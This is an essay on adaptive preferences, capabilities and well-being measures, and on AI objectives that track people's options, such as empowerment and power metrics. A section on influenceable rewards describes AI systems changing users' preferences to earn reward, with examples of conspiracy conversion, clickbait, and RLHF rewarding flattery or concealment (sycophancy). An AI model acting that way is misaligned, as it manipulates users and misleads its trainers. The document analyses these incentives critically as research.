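Donald Bruckner thinks many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes those worth pursuing from the rest. Suppose a pianist injures her hand and takes up teaching. She may want to teach only because she can no longer perform, but if she knows this and is glad of the change, it is hard to see what is wrong with her preference. Bruckner's test is less reliable when deprivation has also shaped the standards people use to judge their preferences. A woman who grew up believing that wives should not own property may still endorse owning none after reflecting on it.

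Calling a preference adaptive can also give officials an excuse to override it. Nussbaum discusses the charge that feminists brainwash women by criticising their entrenched preferences. She replies that tradition and intimidation can weaken people's desire for liberty itself, so deferring to what people now want may serve democracy badly. She also aims to give people options, which they need not use. That is a better defence of a new tap, which does not stop anyone from using the old well, than of a law forcing Vasanti to leave her husband, which would have overridden her choice.

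Baber's proposal keeps a preference theory but still implies that Jayamma was badly placed. On this account, a situation is good for someone to the extent that it satisfies her actual preferences and leaves her able to satisfy others she could easily have had. Suppose Jayamma is content to carry bricks but could easily have wanted to be a supervisor or a clerk, jobs the kiln doesn't offer her. A similar job with promotion open to her would satisfy her present preference just as well, and would be better for her even if she never wanted to move up. The short man who gave up basketball does well on this account, provided that most of the other things he could easily have wanted are still open to him.

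Baber presents this as a version of Sen's approach that needs no objective list. But somebody still has to decide which preferences a person could easily have had. The more thoroughly a woman has learned to expect little, the less easily she could have wanted more, so on this theory the deepest deprivation may look the least bad. A designer could look instead at what similar people want when they have more options. That would help with Jayamma, though the designer would have to decide who counts as similar to her.

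### Did American women become less happy?

If people's standards rise with their options, more freedom could leave them no more satisfied than before, or even less satisfied. American women since the 1970s are a possible example. Their wages rose relative to men's, they overtook men in education, and they gained much more control over whether and when to have children.

Stevenson and Wolfers (2009), in *The Paradox of Declining Female Happiness*, analysed 45,452 answers given between 1972 and 2006 to the General Social Survey, which asked Americans whether they were "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". On their estimates, women were 4 percentage points more likely than men to be very happy at the start of the period and 1 point less likely at the end. Women's happiness fell while men's barely changed. The relative fall was about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly the effect they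 would expect from an 8.5-percentage-point rise in unemployment.

The decline was similar for working mothers and stay-at-home mothers, and it appeared across age groups and education levels. This makes it hard to blame any one burden, such as doing a paid job and then most of the housework. In Europe, happiness rose for both sexes, but more for men.

Stevenson and Wolfers do not claim to know why women's reported happiness fell. Women may have begun to compare themselves with men instead of with other women, or their expectations may have risen faster than society could meet them. Either would suggest that some of women's contentment in 1972 rested on low expectations. But women may have suffered more than men from other social changes, or they may have started to answer the survey question differently.

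Later work suggests that which sex reports higher well-being depends heavily on the data and the question. *The Female Happiness Paradox* (Blanchflower and Bryson, 2024) found strong evidence that men had recently been happier and more satisfied with their lives than women, even before the pandemic. It also found that results for positive feelings depend on which months a survey covers. Yet *The Gender Well-being Gap*, by the same economists and also from 2024, reports that women say they are less cheerful, more depressed and lonelier than men, but happier and more satisfied with their lives. Neither result refutes the earlier decline.

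Briggs sees the decline as a reason not to use happiness as the overriding measure. He predicts that American women would overwhelmingly refuse to return to the social world of the 1970s, because they value the freedoms they have gained since. He thinks it would be paternalistic to tell them they are mistaken. A critic who favours happiness data replied that the women's answers would suffer from the usual errors people make in predicting their feelings. The critic said that if ratings have fallen, we should look for the cause and not assume that life has improved, because something else may have cancelled out the gains.

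The critic is right that a fall in happiness deserves an explanation. But a woman who refuses to go back may expect to be a little less happy today and still want the career she has. If so, her answer is not a mistaken prediction about her feelings. A hedonist would say of her, as of Ana, that what she wants may do her no good.

The poll is also imaginary. Researchers could run a real one among women who were already adults in 1972 and have lived in both worlds, as Ana has lived with and without the truth. Some of these women, though, might favour the 1970s mainly because they miss being young.

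### When the system changes what people want

John Stuart Mill thought men had shaped women's wants on purpose. In a passage Nussbaum quotes, he wrote that each man desired "not a forced slave but a willing one", and that men had used education to this end. The kiln, by contrast, did not underpay Jayamma in order to lower her expectations. A machine-learning system can also shape people's wants without anyone intending it, if changing them is an efficient way to collect reward.

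*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalises this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) depends only on the situation *s*, the system's action *a* and the situation *s*′ that follows. The paper adds a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward also depends on θ, which the system's actions can change. The same person can therefore score the same event differently at different times, so the designer has to choose which θ to use.

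In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now would score each exposure at −100. The first exposure turns him into a believer, who would score each further one at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0 and Bob scores each round as he is when it begins, three rounds of exposure earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system should convert him. If the original Bob scores all three rounds, they earn −300, so the system should leave him alone.

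We cannot tell from the numbers which Bob to trust. The same figures would describe a good education if we replaced the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which a boy dreads at first and then loves.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose evaluation they count:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each moment | Can reward making her easier to please |
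| Final reward | The person she ends up as | Ignores any objections she had before she changed |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her early wants |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves she would have become without the system | Gives up on improving how she would have developed |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her current self, if the system leaves the development of her wants unchanged | May permit little except inaction |
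| Myopic reward | Her current self, one step at a time | Misses later costs and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | A self that the designers treat as authoritative | The designers have to choose that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | May permit only inaction |

Maximising initial reward removes one incentive to change a person's standard, because the system will go on using the old one. But the old standard may itself favour changing her. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximised his initial reward would push him into poetry and keep him there. The same objective would keep serving Jayamma's low expectations even if she later came to want more.

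Some common training methods resemble objectives that reward influence. When engineers use reinforcement learning to make a recommender system collect as many clicks as possible over time, each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, so the objective is close to real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters judge an answer after reading it, which is closer to final reward. An answer that raters favour because it flatters them or hides information can then score as well as a good one. Carroll and colleagues think sycophancy may be an instance of this. The comparison relies on simplified models of both methods, so it identifies an incentive but does not show how often it affects what real systems do.

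Shortening the system's horizon removes only some of this incentive. A system that looks two rounds ahead gains nothing by converting Bob, but one that looks a single step ahead will choose clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A long horizon is also risky. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases in which a person can change only once and cannot change back. They prove that if the changed person would give clearly higher scores on average in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, real-time reward favours changing her if the horizon is long enough.

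Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD allows a system to follow a policy only if every self the person could become would judge it at least as good as doing nothing. They call this test unambiguous desirability. Among the permitted policies, ParetoUD picks one that no other permitted policy beats by one self's standard without doing worse by another's. This protects Bob, but it could also block help for people whose aims deprivation has lowered. Suppose the women in Andhra Pradesh had expected the government's meetings to waste their time, and had cared nothing for the clean water they later demanded. By their earlier standards, the programme would have been worse than doing nothing, so the rule would have forbidden it.

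Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction will often be the only option that passes the test. They conclude that designers must either be very cautious or make contestable judgements about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) applies the worry to a future economy in which AI systems could do much of the valuable cognitive work. If the systems that respond to demand also recommend, persuade and personalise, people's choices are no longer independent evidence of what is good for them. A system may become very good at satisfying wants that it helped to create, strengthen or narrow. Ruan makes a conceptual argument and does not measure how far existing systems do this.

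Narrowing may be the hardest of these effects to detect. Suppose a music service finds that Lena skips fewer songs when it plays only the kind she already likes. Three years later she wants nothing else and rates the service 5 out of 5. Bob would have objected at the start, but Lena enjoyed every song, so her ratings show no sign of a loss. Ruan would judge the service by what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what they would have had without it, so it matters whether Lena could still find and enjoy other music. On Baber's account, it would also matter how much other music she could easily have come to love.

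## Capabilities as the target

To protect Lena's options, the designers of the music service would have to know what those options are and whether she has more or fewer of them than she had three years ago. Any procedure that aims at capabilities needs both kinds of information.

### From a bicycle to a capability set

*Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice* (Robeyns, 2017) explains the approach with a bicycle. A bicycle is a resource, and people mostly want one because it gets them places. How well it does so depends on conversion factors, which can be personal (whether the owner has learned to ride), social (whether people in her town harass women who cycle) or environmental (whether there are decent roads). Two people with identical bicycles can therefore differ greatly in how easily they get about.

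Money has the same limitation. Robeyns describes a study by Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi, who used a Chilean household survey and found that income in itself did not significantly predict shortfalls in health, schooling or child nutrition. The effect of income depended on other characteristics of people, their households and their regions.

A person's functionings are the things she does and is, such as cycling to work or being healthy. Her capability set consists of the combinations of functionings open to her, because some cannot go together. Suppose Nadia could raise a child or work as a nurse, but not both, because there is no nursery nearby. A new nursery would add doing both to her capability set, though each was already open to her on its own.

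A person chooses one combination of the things she could do or be. Sen's contrast between fasting and starving shows why the combinations she didn't choose might also matter. A monk who fasts for a month and a man caught in a famine may be equally undernourished, but the monk could eat and the other man could not. A procedure based only on nourishment would treat them alike, and might pressure the monk to eat.

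### Options that nobody takes

A preference theorist can agree that the starving man is worse off, because he wants food. Briggs offers two harder cases, which involve options that people do not want.

In one example, two girls grow up to be doctors. The first has domineering parents who have chosen her career and control her schooling to make it happen. She doesn't mind, because she wants to be a doctor anyway. The second girl's parents tell her that she can do what she likes, and she picks the same school, activities and career. Both girls get what they want, so most preference theories imply that they are equally well off. Briggs thinks the second girl is much better off because many other lives were open to her.

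His other case compares two cities, one where women can safely walk around at night and one where they can't. Briggs thinks the safe city is better for women even if they don't want to go out at night.

The obvious reply is that people prefer to have options. If a woman wants to be able to go out at night, the safe city satisfies that preference even when she stays at home. This reply covers most real people, but not the girl who doesn't mind being controlled.

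A preference theorist can explain the value of being free to choose a career by appealing to the chance that a person will change her mind. Suppose a girl wants to go into medicine, but there is a 20 per cent chance that she will no longer want to at sixteen. A career is worth 10 to her if she wants it and 4 if she doesn't. With supportive parents, who would let her switch, she can expect 10. With domineering parents, who would insist on medicine, she can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Her freedom is therefore worth 1.2 units in advance, although she will probably never use it, and the calculation counts only satisfied preferences.

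To test whether options are good in themselves, we have to suppose that she will certainly never change her mind or resent her parents. It is then much less obvious that the other girl is better off. Some people will still think that a career is worth more to someone who could have turned it down. But they may be reacting to the parents, who would have treated their daughter badly if she had disagreed with them. The cities example has a similar problem. If women cannot safely walk at night, that is probably because men attack them, which is bad for reasons unrelated to unused options.

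These cases support the claim that a procedure should protect options more strongly than the claim that unused options are part of well-being, because an official or an AI system can almost never be certain that someone will not change her mind.

### Counting options

A procedure meant to enlarge people's capability sets needs a way to compare those sets. Suppose Nadia can work as a nurse or an electrician, while Omar can pack red boxes, blue boxes or green boxes. Most people would say that Nadia has the better set, but it is hard to find a rule that explains why.

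Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible assumptions force us to count options. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, explains the assumptions, which come to this:

1. Any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
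3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they compare.

The assumptions together imply that Omar has more freedom than Nadia. The first assumption implies that being able to work only as a nurse offers as much freedom as being able only to pack red boxes. If we add "electrician" to both sets, the third assumption implies that they still tie, so {nurse, electrician} offers as much freedom as {red, electrician}. In the same way, {electrician} ties with {blue}, and adding "red" to both shows that {red, electrician} ties with {red, blue}. Nadia's two careers therefore offer exactly as much freedom as two of Omar's packing jobs. The second assumption implies that {red, green} offers more freedom than {red}, and adding "blue" to both shows that Omar's three packing jobs offer more freedom than {red, blue}, and so more than Nadia's two careers.

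Pattanaik and Xu thought this way of ranking sets was naive, and took their result as a reason to give up one of the assumptions. They suspected the third assumption, because it applies regardless of how similar the options are. Adding a red car gives you very little if you can already travel by blue car, but a good deal if you could previously travel only by train.

Van Hees tried to repair the third assumption by letting a new option add more freedom the more it differs from those already in the set. Measuring the difference from the nearest existing option leads to a contradiction. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three and four weeks. A one-week holiday alone offers as much freedom as a four-week holiday alone. If we add the three-week holiday to each set, {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}, because three weeks is further from one than from four. If we then add the two-week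 holiday, which is one week away from the nearest option in both sets, {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second, the same reasoning makes {2, 3, 4} beat {1, 2, 3}. Van Hees also ran into impossibilities with several other ways of measuring the difference.

Counting capabilities also gives credit for harmful or trivial ones. Robeyns stresses that functionings are not necessarily good. She quotes Frances Stewart and Séverine Deneulin, who point out that people may be able to commit murder or ride a one-wheeled bicycle. To exclude these abilities or give them less weight, a designer has to judge what they are worth.

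### Valuing a set by its contents

Sen objected to the counting rule because it leaves out preferences. Suppose we include them by giving nursing a value of 9, electrical work 6 and each packing job 2. The table compares three rules and shows what happens if Nadia can no longer become an electrician.

| Rule | Nadia's two careers | Omar's three packing jobs | Nadia with nursing only |
|---|---|---|---|
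| Count the options | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Take the value of the best option | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Add up the values | 15 | 6 | 9 |

The best-option rule correctly puts Nadia ahead. But if the values are her preferences and she picks what she likes best, her set is worth only as much as the option she chooses. By this rule, she loses nothing when electrical work is no longer open to her, and the two future doctors are equally well off again. A procedure that used the rule would therefore just be satisfying preferences. Sen thinks such a loss matters. On his view, as *A framework for expected capability sets* (Fayard, Ríos Insua and Tsoukiàs, 2024) explains it, a set that contains only a person's best option is worse than a larger set from which she would choose the same thing.

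Adding up the values avoids this collapse, since Nadia's total falls from 15 to 9. But it brings back part of the problem with counting. If Omar could pack boxes in eight colours, his total would be 16 and he would overtake her. The designer could count near-identical jobs only once, but would then have to decide which jobs are near-identical.

### Who sets the weights?

Sen's standard is what people have reason to value, which is more demanding than what they happen to want. To apply it, someone has to work out how much each capability is worth.

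Suppose a council can help Owen in one of two ways. A mobility scooter would raise his ability to get about from 2 to 6, and a social club would raise his access to company from 3 to 6. If the two abilities matter equally, the scooter is better, with a gain of 4 against 3. If company matters 1.5 times as much as getting about, the club is better, with a weighted gain of 4.5 against 4.

Van der Deijl (2017), in *The Measurement of Wellbeing in Economics*, argues that the capability approach's own commitments make well-being unusually hard to measure. Its supporters want to measure well-being by functionings and capabilities, and they accept that the same capability can matter more to one person than to another, so each person needs their own weights. The natural way to find those weights is to ask people how satisfied they are or what they prefer. But capability theorists distrust such answers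 because deprived people adapt to what they have.

Van der Deijl considers several solutions. Owen's family might know what matters to him, as a mother may notice that her daughter is not doing well in a dirty factory even though the daughter says she is fine. But whole communities can adapt to deprivation. Public discussion might filter out some people's low expectations, but it would produce one set of weights for everybody.

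Researchers have also taken weights from happiness data. Paul Anand and colleagues judged capabilities by how they contributed to life satisfaction, and Erik Schokkaert proposed giving no weight to functionings that add nothing to happiness. Under his proposal, if gaining the vote would not make disenfranchised women happier, political participation would get no weight, which defeats much of the purpose of switching from happiness to capabilities.

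Van der Deijl concludes that capability theorists must give something up. The least damaging concession is probably to let people's own priorities count, because some people's priorities are less suspect than others'. Someone who has had both good friends and the full use of their legs is in a better position to say which matters more than someone who has never had either. This concession still carries some risk because, as Nussbaum warns, people can learn not to value something just as easily as they can learn not to want it.

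### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

Nussbaum reduces the need for personal weights by asking governments only to bring every citizen up to a threshold on each central capability. She thinks that plenty of one capability does not make up for too little of another. Her list has ten headings: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment.

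Suppose the threshold is 5 for both health and political control. A woman who scores 9 for health and 2 for political control has a higher total than a woman who scores 5 for each, but by Nussbaum's standard the government has failed only the first woman. The government can judge this without knowing how much either woman cares about politics, but it does need to know where to set the thresholds. Nussbaum's list includes no rule for whom to help first when the government cannot bring everyone up to them.

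Sen has refused to endorse a fixed list of capabilities. He thinks the relevant capabilities depend on the purpose of the exercise, and that the people affected should help choose them through public discussion. A relief agency in a famine can concentrate on nourishment and shelter, while a study of inequality in a rich country may need a much longer list. Van der Deijl notes that Sen regards a list like Nussbaum's as compatible with his approach but not required by it.

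Critics accuse Nussbaum of paternalism because her list includes things that some people do not value. She can again reply that nobody has to use an option, so the monk may still fast. She also keeps the items vague so that different cultures can interpret them differently, and offers the list as a political minimum, not a full account of a good life. These replies work less well when money is short, because a villager who is free to ignore a new sports ground still lacks the irrigation pump she asked for.

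Sen is open to the same charge for a different reason. If a capability counts only when people have reason to value it, somebody has to judge their reasons. Leaving this to public discussion does not protect people from their neighbours' judgements. Van der Deijl gives the example of a woman in a conservative religious community who has recently accepted that she is gay. She may think her life is going well while the community strongly disagrees. Sen can answer that public reasoning should be open to dissent and to outside views. But a fixed list of capabilities would protect her more reliably, because it would not depend on what her neighbours thought.

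Robeyns doubts that any capability theory can avoid paternalism entirely. People need some education and reasonable mental health to make use of a choice, so a government that cares about choice may have to make sure children learn to read instead of just offering them lessons.

Sen's approach is also hard to build into a procedure. A ministry's formula or an AI system's objective has to include some capabilities and leave out others, so it contains a list, even if only implicitly. Its designers can follow Sen only by letting the people affected revise that list often enough for their objections to make a difference.

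### Does ignorance take away an option?

Ana's ignorance of the laboratory seemed to limit her capabilities, but not everyone would agree.

One answer is that Ana had the capability all along, and her ignorance only explains why she had not applied. This answer keeps capabilities separate from psychology, and so avoids a serious objection. If one mental state can shrink a person's capability set, it is hard to say which others cannot. Ana's habits, shyness and tastes also help to explain what she does. If we took all of them as fixed, we might conclude that she could only ever have done what she did, and every capability set would contain a single option. *Turning Capabilities into Functionings* (Austin, 2017) reports this objection from the work of Tania Burchardt.

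The other answer is that an option you don't know about isn't really open to you. Suppose a prisoner's cell has a keypad lock that opens with the code 7391. He is physically able to press those keys, but if he doesn't know the code, it would be absurd to tell him he is free to leave. Burchardt herself gives the example of someone who has never seen or heard a piano and so is unlikely to aim to become a concert pianist.

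We can accept the second answer without reducing every set to one option. A person's set contains whatever she could achieve if she wanted to and made an ordinary effort. Her tastes therefore do not limit it, but her ignorance may, because she can want something without knowing how to get it. The prisoner who wants to leave still does not know the code. Ana's position is less extreme. Her ignorance is a small obstacle if a single phone call would turn up the vacancy, and a large one if the laboratory never advertises.

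Austin is more interested in people who know about an option but never seriously consider it. In her example, Deborah and Christine leave school with equally good results. Deborah's parents went to university and have always expected her to go. Nobody close to Christine has gone, and her family may think university is not for people like them, so she takes a job in a call centre. Austin says university is among Christine's "objective" capabilities, because nothing external stops her from going, but not among her "effective" ones.

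Christine seems less free than Deborah. But to enlarge her effective set, a procedure would have to change what she thinks suits her, and a system with that task might shape people's wants to improve its own score. Telling Ana about a vacancy interferes much less. So a designer has good reason to count missing information as a limit on capability, and to be more cautious about counting low aspirations. If Christine has been misinformed about the cost of a degree, an adviser can correct that without telling her what to want.

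The choice between these answers matters in practice when a procedure can inform people. A system built on the first answer would spend its whole budget on creating vacancies and none on telling anyone about them. It would also lose nothing by concealing existing vacancies.

If ignorance limits capability, informing Ana counts as a gain and deceiving her about her options counts as a loss. But the system could then easily raise its score by sending her a list of 4,000 vacancies and recording 4,000 new options, even though she would never find the laboratory among them. The designers would have to check whether people can use what they are told.

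Even on this second view, learning the truth does not always enlarge the capability set. The runner who overestimates her chances may reach a standard she would not have reached otherwise, so correcting her could reduce what she is able to do.

### Seeing what people could have done

A fasting monk and a starving man can weigh the same, though only the monk has the option to eat. Critics of the capability approach have long complained that nobody can observe a capability set directly, as van der Deijl reports. Records usually contain only functionings, such as whether someone is undernourished, has a degree or works.

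Researchers can sometimes infer capabilities from functionings. Robeyns suggests that when one group does worse than another, we should assume that its members have fewer capabilities unless there is a plausible reason why they would choose differently. If girls in a district leave school at twelve and boys at sixteen, we should start by assuming that the girls had less opportunity to stay, not that they dislike school. Hick and Burchardt, whom she quotes, point out that some outcomes need no such assumption. For example, we need not ask whether someone who was assaulted preferred it.

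This works better for groups than for individuals. Someone deciding whether to help one undernourished man still has to find out whether he is fasting. They can ask him, and he will probably know. But if they ask Ana whether she could get a better job, she will say no because of the false belief that the procedure ought to correct.

Another problem is that one person's options can depend on other people's choices, so adding up what each person could do separately exaggerates what they could do together. Robeyns describes a family that can afford higher education for only one child, so the younger child can go only if the older ones have not. Similarly, if an adviser tells fifty clients about a single vacancy, only one can get the post, even if each would get it if nobody else applied.

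### Free but miserable

Suppose Clara is rich, healthy and talented, and can live more or less as she likes, but has been miserable for years. A capability theorist may answer that her capability set is smaller than it looks, because severe depression can make it impossible to work or to enjoy the company of friends, and Nussbaum's list includes emotional health. That is a good answer if Clara is clinically depressed, but it does not help if she could have had a happy career as a vet, chose to become a lawyer, and now spends her evenings alone and bored.

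A colleague who had the same options as Clara and chose well is surely better off than she is. But if well-being consisted in having a good capability set, the two would be equally well off. This is a strong objection to capabilities as a complete theory of well-being, though Sen does not hold that theory. He distinguishes the freedom to achieve well-being from achieved well-being. As van der Deijl points out, Sen's first formal account defined achieved well-being by functionings alone, and he only later allowed that having options might be part of it.

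The objection has less force against capabilities as a target. An agency may decide to give Clara good options and leave the choice to her, even if she sometimes chooses badly. Robeyns connects this with the view that people should be responsible for their choices once they have equal opportunities. She also points out that we often cannot know why someone made a bad choice, or whether we can fairly blame them for it.

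### People who cannot choose for themselves

A baby does not choose from a capability set. Robeyns says that all capability theorists would look at the baby's functionings instead, and make sure that it is actually nourished and healthy. The same applies to adults with very severe cognitive disabilities or advanced dementia, for whom somebody else may have to choose.

This is sensible, but a procedure then needs two targets and a rule for deciding which one applies. Many people fall in between. A man with moderate dementia may be unable to manage his money but able to decide whether to go for a walk, so the rule should probably apply to particular decisions, not to people as a whole. Robeyns also notes that ordinary adults make systematic mistakes, and that a capability theorist could, without inconsistency, either protect them from these mistakes or leave them free to make them. If a designer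 concludes that most people are bad at choosing, a system meant to expand their options could end up choosing for them.

### Ranking without maximising

Sen did not ask anyone to maximise capabilities, and he did not think that every pair of capability sets could be ranked. An incomplete ranking is still enough to make some decisions. Fayard and colleagues describe one that scores each possible life on several dimensions and needs no weights. One set is at least as good as another if, for every life in the second, the first contains a life that scores at least as well on every dimension.

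Suppose a housing office has three plans for Nadia and scores the lives each would make possible, first on health and then on company. Plan A would allow only a life that scores (5, 5). Plan B would let her choose between (6, 5) and (3, 8). Plan C would allow only (9, 4). B beats A because (6, 5) is at least as good on both dimensions and better on one. But neither B nor C beats the other, since C offers better health and B offers more company.

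Sen thought that comparisons of this kind would settle the most important cases, but Van der Deijl is sceptical. A poor man in an Indian slum may have closer family ties than a wealthy New Yorker, in which case we cannot use the rule to conclude that the New Yorker is better off. Scoring higher on every dimension also does not guarantee that one person is better off than another. Someone who loves to travel may gain more from good transport than a homebody gains from excellent transport, even if both have equally bad housing.

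That second problem arises when we compare two people, but the housing office is comparing plans for one person. It can reject plan A without knowing Nadia's priorities, as long as she prefers more health and company to less. It can then tell her what B and C would offer and let her choose.

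## Machine-learning objectives that reward people's options

A housing office can compare three plans for Nadia by hand and ask her which she prefers, but an AI assistant that takes thousands of small actions on someone's behalf needs a score it can compute as it goes. Researchers have proposed several scores that rise when a person can do more, and most do not require information about what that person wants.

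### Empowerment in bits

The best known of these scores is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005. It measures how much a person's actions can affect the later state of the world. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the definition, which in simpler notation is

*C* = max *I*(*A*; *S*′).

Here *A* is the person's next few actions and *S*′ is the state of the world after them. *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information that knowing either *A* or *S*′ gives about the other. The maximum is over all the probabilities with which she might choose her actions. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel from her actions to the resulting state.

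Suppose Ruth is in a hallway with two doors, one to the kitchen and one to the garden. We can tell which door she chose from where she ends up, so her empowerment is 1 bit. If both doors lead to the kitchen, her empowerment is 0. If each door takes her to the wrong place one time in ten, it is about 0.53 bits.

The maximum is hard to compute, so recent work often uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information given how the person actually behaves. This measure leaves out options the person never uses. If Ruth always goes to the kitchen, her effective empowerment is 0 even though the garden door is unlocked. Klyubin's version also counts the unused door, which makes it closer to a capability set.

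### Assistants that do not learn goals

Engineers can train an assistant with its user's empowerment as the reward. Yuqing Du and colleagues did this in 2020, estimating empowerment by simulating random actions to see where they led. In 2024 Vivek Myers and colleagues estimated effective empowerment by contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell real pairings of actions and later states from mismatched ones. This early work mostly used simple grids and video games.

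Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to language models that suggest code. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the future when she writes predictable text, so the assistant should write that text and stop when she has a real choice to make. To build the training data, they cut each program at a random point and had a language model estimate the probability of each remaining word. The assistant learned to produce the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold.

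Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.84, and adding the fourth reduces it to 0.25. With a threshold of 0.8, the assistant learns to write the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

The training set contained 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, with solutions written by another language model. In the main test, a language model simulated the programmer on 554 new problems, accepting or rejecting the assistant's suggestions. Ellis and colleagues compared their method with untrained assistants, some with a cap on the length of their suggestions, and with assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. Their method led to more correct programs than any of these. With the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, it more than doubled the success rate of the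 strongest alternative.

Eighteen people also worked on a Python problem with two assistants, without being told which was which. Fourteen said they would rather use the one trained on empowerment. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions, against 6.2 per cent for the other assistant, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from it.

These results show that the method can produce a useful coding assistant, but they are weaker evidence about empowerment. The user study compared the assistant with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per suggestion. The untrained model made 60 per cent more suggestions, and they were nearly twice as long, so people may just have liked being interrupted less. The threshold in that study was also only about 6 per cent, low enough for the assistant to write all four words in the example above. Predictability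 is also a rough guide to what matters, because a variable's name is hard to predict but rarely important, while a very predictable line may contain a serious mistake.

### How many goals could she reach?

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from the goals a person might have. For each possible goal *g*, the system estimates *V*(*g*), the probability that she would reach it if it were her goal. It then raises each probability to a power ζ, adds up the results and takes the logarithm:

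*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ.

They choose a ζ greater than 1 so that the system prefers reliable options. The table uses their suggested value of 2.

| Situation | Sum of squared probabilities | Power, *W* | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two certain outcomes | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
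| One certain outcome and no choice | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four equally likely outcomes and no influence | 4 × 1/16 = ¼ | −2 bits | 0 bits |

The two metrics differ most in the second row. Someone choosing between two coin tosses influences what happens, but she can't be sure of getting any particular outcome.

The estimate of *V* also allows for people's mistakes. Suppose each option fulfils a different goal, and Ana is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any given wrong one. With six options, she picks correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and her power is 1.1 bits. With 4,000, she picks correctly about once in 540 attempts, and her power falls to −6.2 bits. Her power is highest with six options, so a system using this metric would not send her a list of 4,000 vacancies.

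To combine several people's scores, Heitzig and Potham convert each person's power back into an effective number of options, 2^*W*. The system tries to minimise the sum of the reciprocals of these numbers. If two people have two options each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If one has 1,000 options and the other only one, it is 1.001, which is worse. No gain to someone who already has two options can therefore offset reducing someone else from two to one. A further exponent penalises trading people's power now against their power later.

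The system never tries to find out which goals people have. Heitzig and Potham give two main reasons: preferences change, and different preferences can produce the same behaviour. They also hope to avoid the harm a system could do with a wrong model of someone's goals. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that a system that carries out people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, so designers should make preserving people's long-term agency a separate objective.

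A system that leaves out people's actual goals still needs some of the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be necessary. It needs a list of possible goals and a model of people's errors, habits and expectations of each other. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly trained system might adopt a convenient but inaccurate model.

An experiment tested the metric in a small grid where a locked door blocked a simulated person's way. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour. The grid had only one person, so the experiment could not test the formula for combining people's power.

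### Options that nobody wants

When every outcome is certain, *W* and empowerment both equal the logarithm of the number of options, so they share the main problem with counting options. Omar scores 1.6 bits for his three box-packing jobs, while Nadia scores only 1 bit for her two careers.

Heitzig and Potham briefly consider giving more weight to more plausible goals. That would help Nadia, but someone would have to decide how plausible it is that a person wants to pack green boxes, and the metric was attractive partly because it avoided such questions.

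London and Heidari's model in *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) builds on Sen and Nussbaum and includes what a person values. They describe her by her resources *x* and two sets of conversion factors: her own characteristics *c* and her society's conditions *s*. A use pattern *f*, such as going to the library and borrowing a book, turns resources into functionings, so *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) describes one life she could lead. Her capability set contains all such lives.

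Each person judges these lives by several goals of her own, without having to combine them into one number. One life beats another by the same test as Nadia's housing plans, applied to goals instead of health and company, so the ordering is partial. The "maximal" lives are those that no available life beats. London and Heidari stipulate that the ordering reflects each person's informed, considered values, which they keep separate from her passing desires.

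They set two necessary conditions for an AI system to affect someone permissibly:

1. If she could live above the minimum threshold for every basic capability before, she still can.
2. For each of her maximal lives, she still has an option that is at least as good by her own values.

Real assistance must also either improve her access to basic capabilities or advance her life plans. To advance her plans, it must leave her with something at least as good as each of her maximal lives, and something better than at least one of them. A new option that does neither is at most a "weak benefit". One of the paper's examples is a smart speaker that lets someone play music without reaching for her phone.

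This is much more demanding than empowerment. Suppose a system finds Nadia twenty kinds of packing job but closes off nursing, which she values most. Her empowerment rises from 1 bit to about 4.4 because she now has 21 options instead of two. But the system has wronged her under London and Heidari's second condition, unless one of the other jobs is at least as good by her own values.

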